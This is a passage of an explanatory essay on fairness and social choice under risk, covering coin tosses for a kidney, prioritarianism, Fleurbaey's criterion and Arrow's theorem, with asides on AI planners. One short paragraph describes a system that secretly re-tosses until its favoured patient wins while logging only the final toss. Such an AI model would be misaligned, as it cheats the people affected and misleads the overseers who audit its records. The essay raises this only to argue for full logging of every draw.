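2. If it lands heads, A wins, and the planner can either give A the kidney or toss again, with the second result final.

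The table gives scores for the planner's two options if the coin lands heads, using Epstein and Segal's function with λ = 0.5. The options are scored first as part of a plan made before the toss, then as a new problem after it.

| What the planner does if A wins | Chances before the toss (A, B) | W | Chances after A wins (A, B) | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A the kidney | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
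| Tosses again | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |

Before the toss, the planner's best plan is to accept the result. But once A has won, giving A the kidney looks just like giving it to A without a toss, which she wanted to avoid, so she tosses again. If nothing limits the number of tosses, she has the same reason to reject every result, and nobody ever gets the kidney.

The problem gets worse if every extra toss causes a delay that has a 10% risk of ruining the kidney. A planner who looks only at the future compares tossing again, which gives each patient a 0.45 chance and scores 0.61, with giving A the kidney now, which scores 0.5. She tosses again. After ten such decisions, the chance that the kidney is still usable is 35%.

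Peter Hammond turned this kind of conflict into an argument for independence, an idea he dates to 1980 in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019). Suppose society ranks X at least as high as Y, and a chance event leads either to a choice between X and Y or to Z. Hammond assumes that a planner who reaches the choice should treat it as the start of a new problem, so X is acceptable. He also assumes that only consequences matter, so it makes no difference whether she decides on the spot or chooses a complete plan in advance. In advance, she is choosing between a mixture of X and Z and a mixture of Y and Z. The first must therefore be at least as good as the second, which is what independence requires.

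In the kidney case, X is another toss, Y is giving the kidney to A, and Z is giving it to B. Diamond's planner ranks X above Y, but she ranks the mixture of Y and Z above the mixture of X and Z, so she has to give up one of Hammond's assumptions.

### Risks that people have already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that each choice starts a new problem. On his view, a risk that someone has borne is used up but can still be relevant to later choices. B had a half chance of the kidney, and the planner can take this into account when B asks for another toss. Machina was writing about individuals, but Epstein and Segal think the argument is much stronger for society, where respect for a fair process is a good reason to consider past risks. They also point out that a planner who kept reopening her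 decisions would probably lose all credibility.

They show how to do this formally. After a draw, the planner should rank the remaining options by what they contribute to the original plan, including the branches that didn't happen. In the kidney case, this replaces the original function with

W* = 0.5(uA² + uB²) + 2uAuB + 2uA + uB.

The last two terms give B less weight than A, because B would have received the kidney if the coin had landed the other way. Giving the kidney to A now scores 2.5, compared with 2.25 for tossing again and 1.5 for giving it to B. The planner accepts the result without changing her mind about the value of fair chances.

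Epstein and Segal's other example shows why people might want a planner to keep to her plan. Two people need one indivisible treatment, worth 10 to either, and there are two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to each person, and two units are worth 3. Society's objective is the product of the two utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money, so the winner ends up with 12 and the loser with 2. But after the toss, a planner who maximizes the product again will give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If she always did this, each person's expected utility would be 6.5 instead of 7, so both would object in advance. The updated function keeps the money equally divided. A planner who still wants to compensate the loser must care about how unequal people end up, as well as their chances.

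Hammond has two worries about this approach, which he discusses with Mongin. First, if the rest of a decision tree can differ from an otherwise identical new tree when there is risk, he asks why it couldn't also differ when there is no risk. His argument that a rational planner has a consistent ranking at all depends on treating the two as equivalent. Second, planners would have to investigate what came before every decision, including any resolutions they had made.

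The first worry has a fairly good answer. One can count past risks without counting every rejected option, because B had a real chance of getting what B lost when the coin landed heads, while nobody had a chance of getting an option that the planner simply rejected. The second worry describes a real drawback. A planner who values fair chances needs records, and two planners with the same options and values may rightly choose differently because their records differ.

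### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, tries to keep independence while accepting that a coin toss can make the choice fairer. If A gets the kidney without a draw, B is treated unfairly and also misses out on a kidney, whereas if A wins a toss, B only misses out. These are different outcomes, so independence doesn't require a planner to treat them as equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, compare this to the distinction between a good that someone obtained honestly and one she obtained dishonestly.

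Suppose being treated unfairly is itself a harm of size f. Single then causes a total harm of 1 + f and Lottery causes 1, so Lottery is better on a plain sum. Cheaper Single also singles out A and causes 0.8 + f, so it is worse than Lottery if f is more than 0.2. The planner also no longer wants to toss the coin again, because B has had a fair chance and giving A the kidney does B no further harm.

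Hammond accepts a version of this. He would count equality of outcomes and opportunities among the consequences, provided they are good for the individuals concerned. He and Broome can therefore recommend a coin toss without giving up independence. They instead reject the assumption that a list of who receives what completely describes an outcome.

Redescribing the outcomes could justify any violation of independence, because someone can always say that they differed in some way the original description left out. To prevent this, Broome distinguishes outcomes only when the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. But we then have to decide whether unfairness matters before we can apply independence, so the axiom can't show that Diamond was wrong. It can still constrain a planner who has settled on a value for f, because she must use the same value in every decision.

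Including the fair toss in the description of the outcome also creates a technical difficulty. Harsanyi's theorem requires society to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that makes a given outcome certain. But no lottery can make it certain that A gets the kidney by winning a fair toss, because a toss that A was bound to win wouldn't be fair. Bradley and Stefánsson also question whether one can redescribe the outcomes without contradiction.

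### What a half chance is worth

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that individuals satisfy the expected utility axioms. If they do, a half chance of the kidney is worth half as much to each patient as the kidney, so a sum can't favour the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson drop this assumption. If a half chance were worth 0.6 to each patient, the toss would score 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to one of them outright.

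The best-known alternatives to expected utility theory justify a coin toss even less well. In rank-dependent utility theory, a function r adjusts the weight of each probability. Cautious people have a function such as r(p) = p², which makes a half chance of the kidney worth only a quarter of the kidney. A planner who adds up the value of each patient's prospects should then avoid the toss, because it scores 0.5 and giving the kidney to one patient outright scores 1. Some psychologists and economists instead use a curve that gives small chances extra weight and large ones less. A planner who used that curve might draw lots among three patients but not between two.

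Bradley and Stefánsson give a general condition for when a planner should prefer a coin toss to an outright gift. Suppose $100 can go to either Ann or Bob, who have the same attitude to risk. Let c be the certain sum that each finds as good as a half chance of $100. Let e be the sum such that the planner finds giving e to both as good as giving $100 to one and nothing to the other. If the planner respects unanimous preferences, she prefers the toss exactly when c is greater than e, which means that she dislikes inequality more than Ann and Bob dislike risk. If Ann and Bob are cautious and the planner doesn't mind inequality, she should prefer to give the money outright to one of them.

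Their own theory treats a chance as a good with diminishing returns, so the step from no chance to a half chance is worth more than the step from a half chance to certainty. They argue that this also explains why many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red than on one with an unknown mixture. Suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black. A bet on red then has a winning chance of either 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5 on average. The known urn gives a half chance, which is worth more than 0.5.

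If a chance p of escaping harm is worth √p to the person who has it, Lottery scores 3.46, Cheaper Single 3.45 and Single 3. An ex ante prioritarian who used a square root would get the same scores, but would use it to represent how much priority a person should get rather than how much the chance is worth to them.

That makes the theory depend on whether people value chances in this way, and some may not. A patient who lost the toss may say that the chance did her no good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that having a chance is good for someone whether or not she prefers it, and that an egalitarian has reason to equalise chances even if chances don't have diminishing returns. The second reply is safer, but it relies on the value of equality, so it won't persuade someone who only wants to maximise the sum.

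The theory can also favour biased lotteries. If the value of extra chances falls off faster for Ann than for Bob, Bradley and Stefánsson say that some lottery giving Ann the better chance will produce more good than equal chances would. But this depends on exactly how the value of a chance rises with its size for each person. If a chance p is worth √p to Ann and p to Bob, the total is highest when Ann's chance is only 0.25, because that already gives her half the value of the good. Bradley and Stefánsson add that planners will rarely know enough to adjust the odds, and that rewarding a taste for risk would encourage people to become less cautious.

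The theory also doesn't stop the planner from tossing again. After A wins, a new toss would give B another 50% chance, and a planner who adds up the value of current chances will count this as a new benefit. To accept the first result, she has to take into account that B has already had a chance.

### Systems that re-plan after every draw

Many AI systems choose an action, observe the result and then plan again from the current situation. If such a system values equal chances but keeps no record of past draws, it is in the same position as the planner who keeps tossing the coin. What the system needs to remember depends on which view in the dispute is right.

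| Position | Premise it rejects | What the system must remember after a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | An equal chance makes a choice better in itself | Nothing about the draw |
| Epstein and Segal | Independence holds for society | What each person stood to gain in the branches that didn't happen |
| Broome | An outcome is just who receives what | Whether each person has had fair treatment |
| Bradley and Stefánsson | Individuals satisfy the expected utility axioms | Which chances people have already had |

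In Epstein and Segal's version, the function stays quadratic after every draw and only the coefficients on individual utilities change, so the system can store the effect of all past draws as one number per person.

A limit on the number of draws would prevent endless tossing, but the system could still reject results until it reached the limit. If it may toss up to ten times and rejects every result it can, A and B still have equal chances, but they wait through nine tosses that don't count. It would be better for the system to commit to the first result unless new facts emerge, such as a test showing that the kidney wouldn't suit A.

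Being able to draw again also makes cheating easier. A system that slightly favours A could discard the result and toss again whenever B wins. With up to three tosses, A's chance of getting the kidney would rise from 50% to 87.5%, while a record of the final toss alone would look fair. To prevent this, the developers would have to log every draw and fix the rule for accepting a result before the first draw.

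## Judging equality before or after the risk is resolved

Lottery and Shared Fate have the same risk profile, although Lottery always harms one person and Shared Fate harms everyone or nobody. So any rule that uses only the risk profile, such as the sum, ex ante maximin or Epstein and Segal's functions, ranks them equally. To distinguish them, a rule must also take into account whether A and B are harmed together or one is harmed instead of the other.

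### Priority before and after

A prioritarian can apply the concave function at two points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ex ante prioritarianism, which transforms each person's expected utility and adds up the results, from ex post prioritarianism, which transforms people's utilities in each possible outcome, adds them up and then averages over the outcomes. Here are the scores with a square root:

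| Policy | Ex ante priority | Ex post priority |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery | 3.46 | 3 |
| Shared Fate | 3.46 | 3 |
| Cheaper Single | 3.45 | 3.2 |
| Wider Spread | 3.35 | 2.8 |

Because harm is all-or-nothing here, the ex post scores are the expected number of people who escape it, so they rank the policies exactly as the sum does.

The ex post rule also ties Lottery with Shared Fate, however severe the harm. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so averaging each person's transformed utility separately and then adding the averages gives the same result. The rule therefore depends on the final outcomes each person might face, but not on how those outcomes are combined with other people's.

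### A gamble that is better for everyone

Ex post priority can reject a gamble that is better in expectation for everyone. Suppose one person can have a utility of 0.49 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 1, which has an expected utility of 0.5. If the rule maximizes the expected square root of utility, it chooses the certain 0.49, because that option scores 0.7 and the toss scores 0.5. It makes the same choice if four people share a single toss, even though they would all end up equally well off.

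Wlodek Rabinowicz accepted this consequence in 2002. He argued that prioritarians should deny that a prospect that is better for everyone is always better overall, because priority weights belong to moral evaluation and not to prudence. The morally best prospect can then differ from the one that is best for a person, even when nobody else is involved.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think this is a serious mistake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their case, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and needs treatment before anyone knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would give her a utility of 4 if she develops that impairment and 7 if she develops the slight one. The treatment for the slight impairment would give her 2 or 10, respectively. The second treatment has the higher expected utility, 6 compared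 with 5.5, but ex post priority, using the square root of utility, favours the first, 2.32 to 2.29.

Suppose that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and that only one of them can be treated. Treating Bernard leaves him at 4 and Chimwala at 7, while treating Chimwala leaves Bernard at 2 and Chimwala at 10. Ex post priority favours treating Bernard for the same reason it favoured the first treatment for Anandi. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the cases are morally different, because Anandi might lose from a gamble taken for her own sake, whereas Bernard would lose so that someone else could gain.

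Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, defended prioritarianism against Otsuka and Voorhoeve and proposed a hybrid principle that combines ex ante and ex post priority. If the two parts get equal weight and both use a square root, the hybrid gives the answers that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want. Anandi gets the treatment with the higher expected utility, because its ex ante advantage (2.45 to 2.35) is larger than its ex post disadvantage. Bernard still gets priority over Chimwala, because the two parts agree when there is no risk. But the hybrid only weakens the original problem, since one person would still have to accept a certain 0.4 instead of the coin toss between 0 and 1.

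Others reply that priority is a principle for settling conflicts between people, so it doesn't apply to Anandi. This restriction is natural, but it leaves the rule incomplete, because many policies create a conflict in some outcomes and not in others, and the rule must also cover such policies.

### A choice that is certain to turn out worse

Ex ante priority handles Anandi's case easily, because it always ranks options by expected utility when only one person is involved. But it ranks Lottery above Single, as Diamond does, so it violates independence. It also violates dominance, a much weaker condition which says that one policy is better than another if it leads to a better outcome whatever happens.

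Suppose a sixth policy would leave all four people at 0.6 for certain. The square-root rule scores this outcome at 3.10. Lottery is certain to leave one person at 0 and three at 1, which scores 3, so dominance favours the sixth policy. But Lottery gives everyone an expected utility of 0.75, so ex ante priority scores it at 3.46 and ranks it above the sixth policy.

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives a similar example about climate change. In one scenario the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution is much worse than without climate change. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while knowing the result will be terrible.

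The sixth policy creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks 0.6 each is better than one person at 0 and three at 1. Dominance requires choosing the sixth policy, but ex ante Pareto requires choosing Lottery, which gives everyone higher expected utility. Only someone who ranks the outcomes the other way, by their sum, for example, can satisfy both principles.

### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey keeps dominance and limits ex ante Pareto to cases where everyone's fate is the same. His criterion, the expected equally distributed equivalent, takes two steps:

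1. For each possible outcome, find the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it.
2. Average these levels over the outcomes, weighted by probability.

With a square root, the first step means averaging people's square roots and squaring the result. If nobody suffers harm, the equivalent level is 1. With one victim it is (3/4)² = 0.5625, with two it is 0.25, with three 0.0625 and with four 0. The second step gives these scores:

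| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 × 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Lottery | 1 × 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Shared Fate | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 | 0.75 |
| Cheaper Single | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5625 | 0.65 |
| Wider Spread | 0.24 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.5625 + 0.26 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.0625 | 0.54 |

Shared Fate is now clearly better than Lottery, and even better than Cheaper Single, which has a lower expected harm.

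The argument for the criterion follows the same two steps. The first replaces each outcome of a policy with its equally distributed equivalent. Dominance implies that this leaves the policy no better or worse, provided society's ranking is continuous. Everyone now faces the same gamble, and Fleurbaey thinks it would be hard to justify overriding their shared interest in the highest expected utility. So the policy must be as good as the average of the equivalents. Because squaring in the first step returns the figure to units of utility, a certain 0.49 scores 0.49 and a shared coin toss scores 0.5. The criterion therefore accepts the toss that ex post priority rejected.

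The criterion doesn't support Diamond's preference, because it ranks Single and Lottery equally. In his 2006 paper, Fleurbaey defends this ranking by imagining a device that already has the winner's name written on it. An impartial planner doesn't care whose name it is, so it shouldn't matter whether she can read it. He argues that a coin toss is like the unreadable device, since the starting conditions already determine who will win.

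He also suggests a way to rank Shared Fate above Lottery and Lottery above Single, which he takes to be the intuitive order. People live through the time before the draw, and their prospects may affect how well that time goes. If half the value of each life came from expected utility and half from final utility, Shared Fate would score 0.75, Lottery 0.73 and Single 0.56. But this works only if having good prospects before the draw makes a life better. A victim who never knew about the draw would get no such benefit.

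### Unaffected people

The criterion's main technical drawback is that people whom a decision doesn't affect can change the result. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or toss a coin for 4.2 or 0.2. If she is the only person, she should toss, since the expected utility is 2.2. If there is also Bob, who has 2 whatever she does, the equivalent levels are 3.00 if Ann wins and 0.87 if she loses. Their average is 1.93, which is less than the certain 2, so by Fleurbaey's criterion she should not toss.

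Bob might be long dead, and Fleurbaey admits that it seems wrong for the utility of past generations to affect which risks the living may take. He also proves that the problem is hard to avoid. If society satisfies dominance and follows a group's expected utility whenever its members share a risk and everyone else faces none, it must maximise a weighted sum.

His best reply is that the comparison with the past may matter after all. Some versions of the criterion let future people take any risk that is good for them in expectation, as long as they are sure to end up better off than their ancestors. The past matters only when they might fall below that level, which resembles familiar principles of sustainability. This makes the result less strange when the comparison is between generations, but it doesn't help much in Ann's case, since she could reasonably ask why her gamble should depend on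 Bob.

### Deciding as if with full information

Fleurbaey's criterion ranks 0.6 each above Lottery, so it sometimes overrides what is better in expectation for everyone. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that it should. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one with excellent sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better outcome.

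The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian who thought only of Adam would choose it, and so would a guardian who thought only of Bill. But Teresa gives extra weight to the worse-off. If she knew which child would be the unlucky one, she would choose the first medicine for his sake, whether he was Adam or Bill. She can work this out without knowing who it will be, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now. The guardians agree on the second only because they don't know who will lose. If they found out, the unlucky child's guardian would object.

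This is a strong argument against combining ex ante Pareto with a strong concern for the worst-off, but it gives no reason to have that concern. Someone who maximises the sum would choose the second medicine even after learning who would lose. A square-root prioritarian would too, because on their view 1 and 0.65 are as good as 0.816 each. Only power means with exponents below about −0.33 rank the first medicine higher.

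The argument also doesn't apply to a single patient or to people who share the same fate. If Adam were the only patient, a fully informed Teresa would choose the second medicine in one case and the first in the other, so she couldn't predict her informed choice. This is why Fleurbaey can reject ex ante Pareto for Lottery and still follow expected utility for a shared coin toss.

It also doesn't rule out caring about fair chances. If losing a fair draw is less unfair than losing without a chance, Teresa should count the draw as part of the outcome, as Broome does. She would then compare 0.8 each with 1 and 0.65 after a fair draw. Her answer still wouldn't depend on who lost, but it might now favour the second medicine.

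Consent is a harder problem, because overruling Adam and Bill would look paternalistic if they were adults who understood the odds and both asked for the second medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve tentatively answer that Adam and Bill's judgment is still poorly informed and that the medicine is Teresa's to give. But they accept that an agent Adam and Bill had both hired to pursue their expected interests might have good reason to comply. The distinction matters for AI systems because a personal assistant looks more like the hired agent, while a system that allocates public resources looks more like Teresa.

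### When everyone shares the bad luck

Many people would rank Lottery above Shared Fate if the harm were death, because one death seems more bearable than a chance of losing everybody. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out that this preference for avoiding catastrophes conflicts with a preference for spreading risk. Fleurbaey illustrates the conflict with two people and three policies, each with one expected death:

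| Policy | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person dies for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent risks of one half | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both die or neither does | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each step down the table takes a probability of 0.5 away from one death and divides it equally between no deaths and two deaths. A planner who gives each number of deaths a fixed value and maximises the average value must therefore approve both steps or neither. If she prefers independent risks to a certain victim, she must prefer the shared risk to both.

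Fleurbaey's criterion approves both steps because each additional victim counts for less than the one before. With four people, the first victim lowers the equivalent level by 0.4375 and the fourth lowers it by only 0.0625. The criterion would allow up to a 43.75% chance of harming all four people to avoid harming one for certain, although this raises the expected number of victims from 1 to 1.75. In a large population, the square-root version would allow almost twice the expected harm. With a steeper curve, the criterion would allow more, and ex post maximin, an extreme case of the criterion, has no such limit.

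Fleurbaey suspects that the wish to avoid catastrophes rests on an illusion. Equality favours a small chance that everyone in a group gains $10 over a certain gain of $10 for one member, if the expected total is the same. He thinks the same should hold for losing $10, and for death, which he sees as only a larger loss. He allows two exceptions. First, one might care most about minimising the number of people who suffer a terrible loss, as in triage. Second, killing a whole population also prevents its descendants from existing, so the harm may grow much faster than the number of deaths.

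The second exception covers human extinction, but smaller disasters can also do extra damage, for example by killing everyone who could have cared for the survivors' children. A planner can count such effects as further harms without changing the rule. Even without these effects, four deaths together might seem worse than four separate deaths, an idea Bovens takes more seriously than Fleurbaey does. Bovens thinks a policy analyst may reasonably worry most about catastrophe when food poisoning kills people, and most about inequality when it only leaves them with medical bills.

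Bovens represents the two concerns with the same square-root function. For inequality, he applies it across people within each outcome. For catastrophe, he first averages people's utilities within each outcome and then applies the function across outcomes. The first method gives Lottery 0.5625 and Shared Fate 0.75, as Fleurbaey's criterion does, and the second swaps the scores. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to prefer either ranking. The choice matters for self-driving cars because a software fault that affects a whole fleet at once resembles Shared Fate much more than brake wear that affects one car at a time does.

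### Equal chances and nearly equal outcomes

Sometimes a planner can equalise people's prospects and also limit how unequal they end up. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to put a facility when people report their locations and might lie. Suppose two people live 2 km apart and need a clinic. If it is built halfway, each travels 1 km. If a coin toss decides whose home it is built next to, each still has an expected journey of 1 km, but one of them always travels 2 km.

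The halfway rule encourages people to lie, because someone who claims to live further out moves the clinic closer to her real home. Along a straight road, Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that tossing a coin between the two outermost reported locations removes the incentive to lie and still makes the largest expected journey as short as possible. But no rule that removes this incentive can guarantee that the expected journey of whoever ends up furthest away is less than 1.5 times the minimum. An older rule, by Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz, reaches this limit by choosing the halfway point half of the time and each end a quarter of the time. Each of the two people still expects to travel 1 km, so this rule does as well as the coin toss ex ante and better ex post.

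Researchers in fair division have developed similar combinations, called "best of both worlds" methods. A common ex ante goal is envy-freeness, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's prospects to her own. Exact envy-freeness is often impossible ex post because the goods are indivisible, so a method may instead guarantee envy-freeness up to one good, meaning that removing one item from the other person's share would eliminate any envy. Other methods give each of n people an expected share worth at least 1/n of the total by her own valuation, and a weaker guarantee about what she finally receives.

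Suppose two patients have equal claims to three identical doses of a drug. Tossing one coin for all three doses gives each patient an expected 1.5 doses, but one patient gets nothing. Giving each patient one dose and tossing a coin for the third keeps the expected shares the same, but one patient ends up with two doses and the other with one. A system that hands out many small burdens, such as night shifts, could use the same method to keep one person from getting far more than their share through bad luck.

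With a single indivisible harm, the method can't improve on Lottery, because one person must bear all of it. These guarantees also only compare people with one another, so they don't limit the total harm. Shared Fate would satisfy them perfectly even if the chance of harming all four people rose from 25% to 90%.

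## What the impossibility theorems rule out

The rules compared so far all start from numbers that measure how well each person fares. Designers often have less information, such as votes or surveys that show only how people rank the options. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn such rankings into a collective ranking and also meet a few conditions that seem modest.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three policies spread a risk of harm over Ann, Bob and Chloe, who each care only about their own risk:

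| Policy | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chloe's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose Ann ranks three policies X, Y, Z from best to worst, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Chloe ranks them Z, X, Y. If they vote on two policies at a time, Ann and Chloe choose X over Y, Ann and Bob choose Y over Z, and Bob and Chloe choose Z over X. Whichever policy is chosen, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

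### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
4. Non-dictatorship: nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case, whatever the others want.
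5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.)

When there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. It fails the fifth because a voter can push one option below another in the overall ranking by moving it down past options that have no chance of winning.

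The reason is easy to see for three people if the rule also treats all people and all options alike. Independence then means that only the number of people on each side can matter. When two people disagree with one, the rule must always follow the majority, always follow the minority, or always declare a tie. Following the majority produces Condorcet's circle, and following the minority reverses it. Declaring a tie fails if Ann ranks the policies X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them X, Z, Y and Chloe ranks them Y, X, Z. X then ties with Y, and Y with Z, so X should tie with Z, but all three prefer X to Z. Arrow's proof also covers rules that favour some people or some options.

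One way to avoid the impossibility is to restrict the rankings people can have. If the options lie along a line, as speed limits do, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a ranking. This helps when people disagree about how much caution to take, but not when they disagree about who should bear a harm. Ann, Bob and Chloe have the simplest self-interested preferences, but majority voting among them still produces a cycle.

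Rankings also leave out the size of each person's risk. If Bob's risk under X rose from 0.5 to 0.9, nobody's ranking would change, so a rule based on rankings alone would give the same result. Yet X would now have a total risk of 1.3, compared with 0.9 for each of the others.

### Utilities without comparisons

Sen proved in 1970 that using utilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we can also compare one person's utilities with another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain why. If Ann's scale has no connection to Bob's, we can stretch or shift it without changing any facts. Her utilities of 0.8 and 0.5 for two options could just as well be 100 and 0, or 0.51 and 0.5. The size of the gap therefore can't affect how a rule ranks the two options. The rule can use only which option she prefers, which is the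 information Arrow started with.

Suppose option P gives Ann 0.8 and Bob 0.3, while Q gives Ann 0.5 and Bob 0.9. The sum is higher for Q, at 1.4 against 1.1. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, she still prefers P and would make the same choice between any two gambles, but the sum is now higher for P, at 8.3 against 5.9. Maximin has the same weakness. It ranks Q higher at first, but ranks P higher if we divide Ann's original utilities by ten.

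The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (Ann is worse off than Bob), of units (Ann loses twice as much as Bob gains) and with a zero point. The rules need different kinds of comparison, even when there is no risk:

| Rule | What must be comparable between people | Changes that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains and losses | Multiplying all utilities by one positive number, or adding a different constant for each person |
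| Maximin and leximin | Levels | Applying one increasing function to everyone's utilities |
| Generalised Gini | Levels, gains and losses | Multiplying all utilities by one positive number, or adding one constant to them all |
| Prioritarian, with a square root | Levels, gains and losses, and a common zero | Multiplying all utilities by one positive number |
| Prioritarian, with −e^(−u) | Levels, and gains and losses in a fixed unit | Adding one constant to all utilities |

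Maximin looks the least demanding of these only when there is no risk. Under risk, both its ex ante and ex post versions take averages, which depend on the sizes of the gaps between harms.

Suppose a designer can compare levels, gains and losses across people, but has no common zero or fixed unit. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with three or more people, a rule must either be leximin or agree with the sum whenever two totals differ, provided it treats everyone alike, favours gains that leave nobody worse off, satisfies separability and isn't strongly biased towards inequality. The Gini function avoids this result only because it violates separability. If the rule must also be continuous, it must be the sum.

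Any argument this gives for the sum depends on how little the designer knows. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) reconstruct three of Harsanyi's arguments in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* and find that none leads to the classical sum if we have complete information about people's well-being. To get the sum, we have to assume that the zero and the unit of the scale mean nothing, an assumption they consider "quite arbitrary". If zero marks the point below which life is not worth living, a rule that ignores it discards important information.

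Comparisons between people are harder for some measures than for others. Anyone can count broken bones or years of life lost, but nobody can feel another person's pain. Engineers will therefore find injuries easier to compare than satisfaction, although the same broken finger matters more to a pianist than to most people.

### Putting everyone on the same range

Another solution is to stipulate how different people's utilities compare. Relative utilitarianism gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option 1, then adds the utilities across people. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten now makes no difference, because the normalisation cancels it. But this violates Arrow's fifth condition, since the best and worst options determine how much the gap between any two others counts.

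In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive two aggregation rules from the expected utility axioms, a strong Pareto condition and equal treatment of people. The first normalises utilities over the available options, so adding an option can change how two others compare. The second normalises them over all possible options, so preferences about unavailable options can affect the result.

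One example involves five children. Under x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If only x and y are available, the first version gives each of the four children a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth child the reverse, so x wins by 4 to 1. With two options, this version is a majority vote. The second version also includes possible outcomes in which one of the other four dies. If one toy is then worth 0.001 on each child's scale and recovery is worth 1, y wins by 4.996 to 4.

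An engineer could easily make the first version's mistake by normalising expected utilities over the five policies. B's expected utility is never below 0.7, so normalising stretches the range from 0.7 to 1 and gives it too much weight, and the same happens to C and D. Single then scores 3 and Lottery 1.5, although their plain sums are equal.

The second version avoids this, but it assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that this might equate the welfare of someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar. The assumption is also doubtful for medical decisions. If the best possible outcome for a very old patient is one more year of life, losing that year could count as much as a child losing seventy years.

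### Different probabilities and spurious agreement

A second family of theorems concerns people who disagree about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, but one person may think a self-driving car is safe while another expects it to crash. If people hold different probabilities as well as different values, a planner who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must in general follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, traces this basic result to Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s.

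The reason is clearest when each person cares about some prizes that matter to nobody else. If a bet's prizes matter only to Ann, everyone else is indifferent between such bets, so if Ann counts at all, the planner must rank them as Ann does, which means using Ann's probabilities. For bets that matter only to Bob, the planner must use Bob's probabilities. If their probabilities differ, the planner can't do both, so either Ann or Bob must get no weight.

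Letting the planner leave some comparisons open doesn't help much. Nakamura allows everyone, including the planner, to consider many probabilities and find some more plausible than others. Somebody still gets no weight unless there is a probability distribution that everyone finds most plausible. If Ann's single most plausible chance of a crash is 2% and Bob's is 2.1%, the planner has to ignore one of them.

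This would be more troubling if unanimous preferences always deserved respect. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* has an example in which they don't. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) compares a reform with a status quo worth 0 to both Ann and Bob. The reform has these payoffs:

| | If state A occurs | If state B occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 |
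| Bob | −70 | 30 |
| Total | −40 | −40 |

Suppose Ann is 80% sure of state A and Bob is 80% sure of state B. Under the reform, each would gain 30 in the state they think likely and lose 70 in the other. Each therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so both want the reform, even though their combined loss is 40 in either state. They both want it only because they have different beliefs about the odds, which economists call spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example: supporters and opponents of an amendment both accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Two groups of users might likewise accept a risky AI product because each expects the product's errors to harm the other group.

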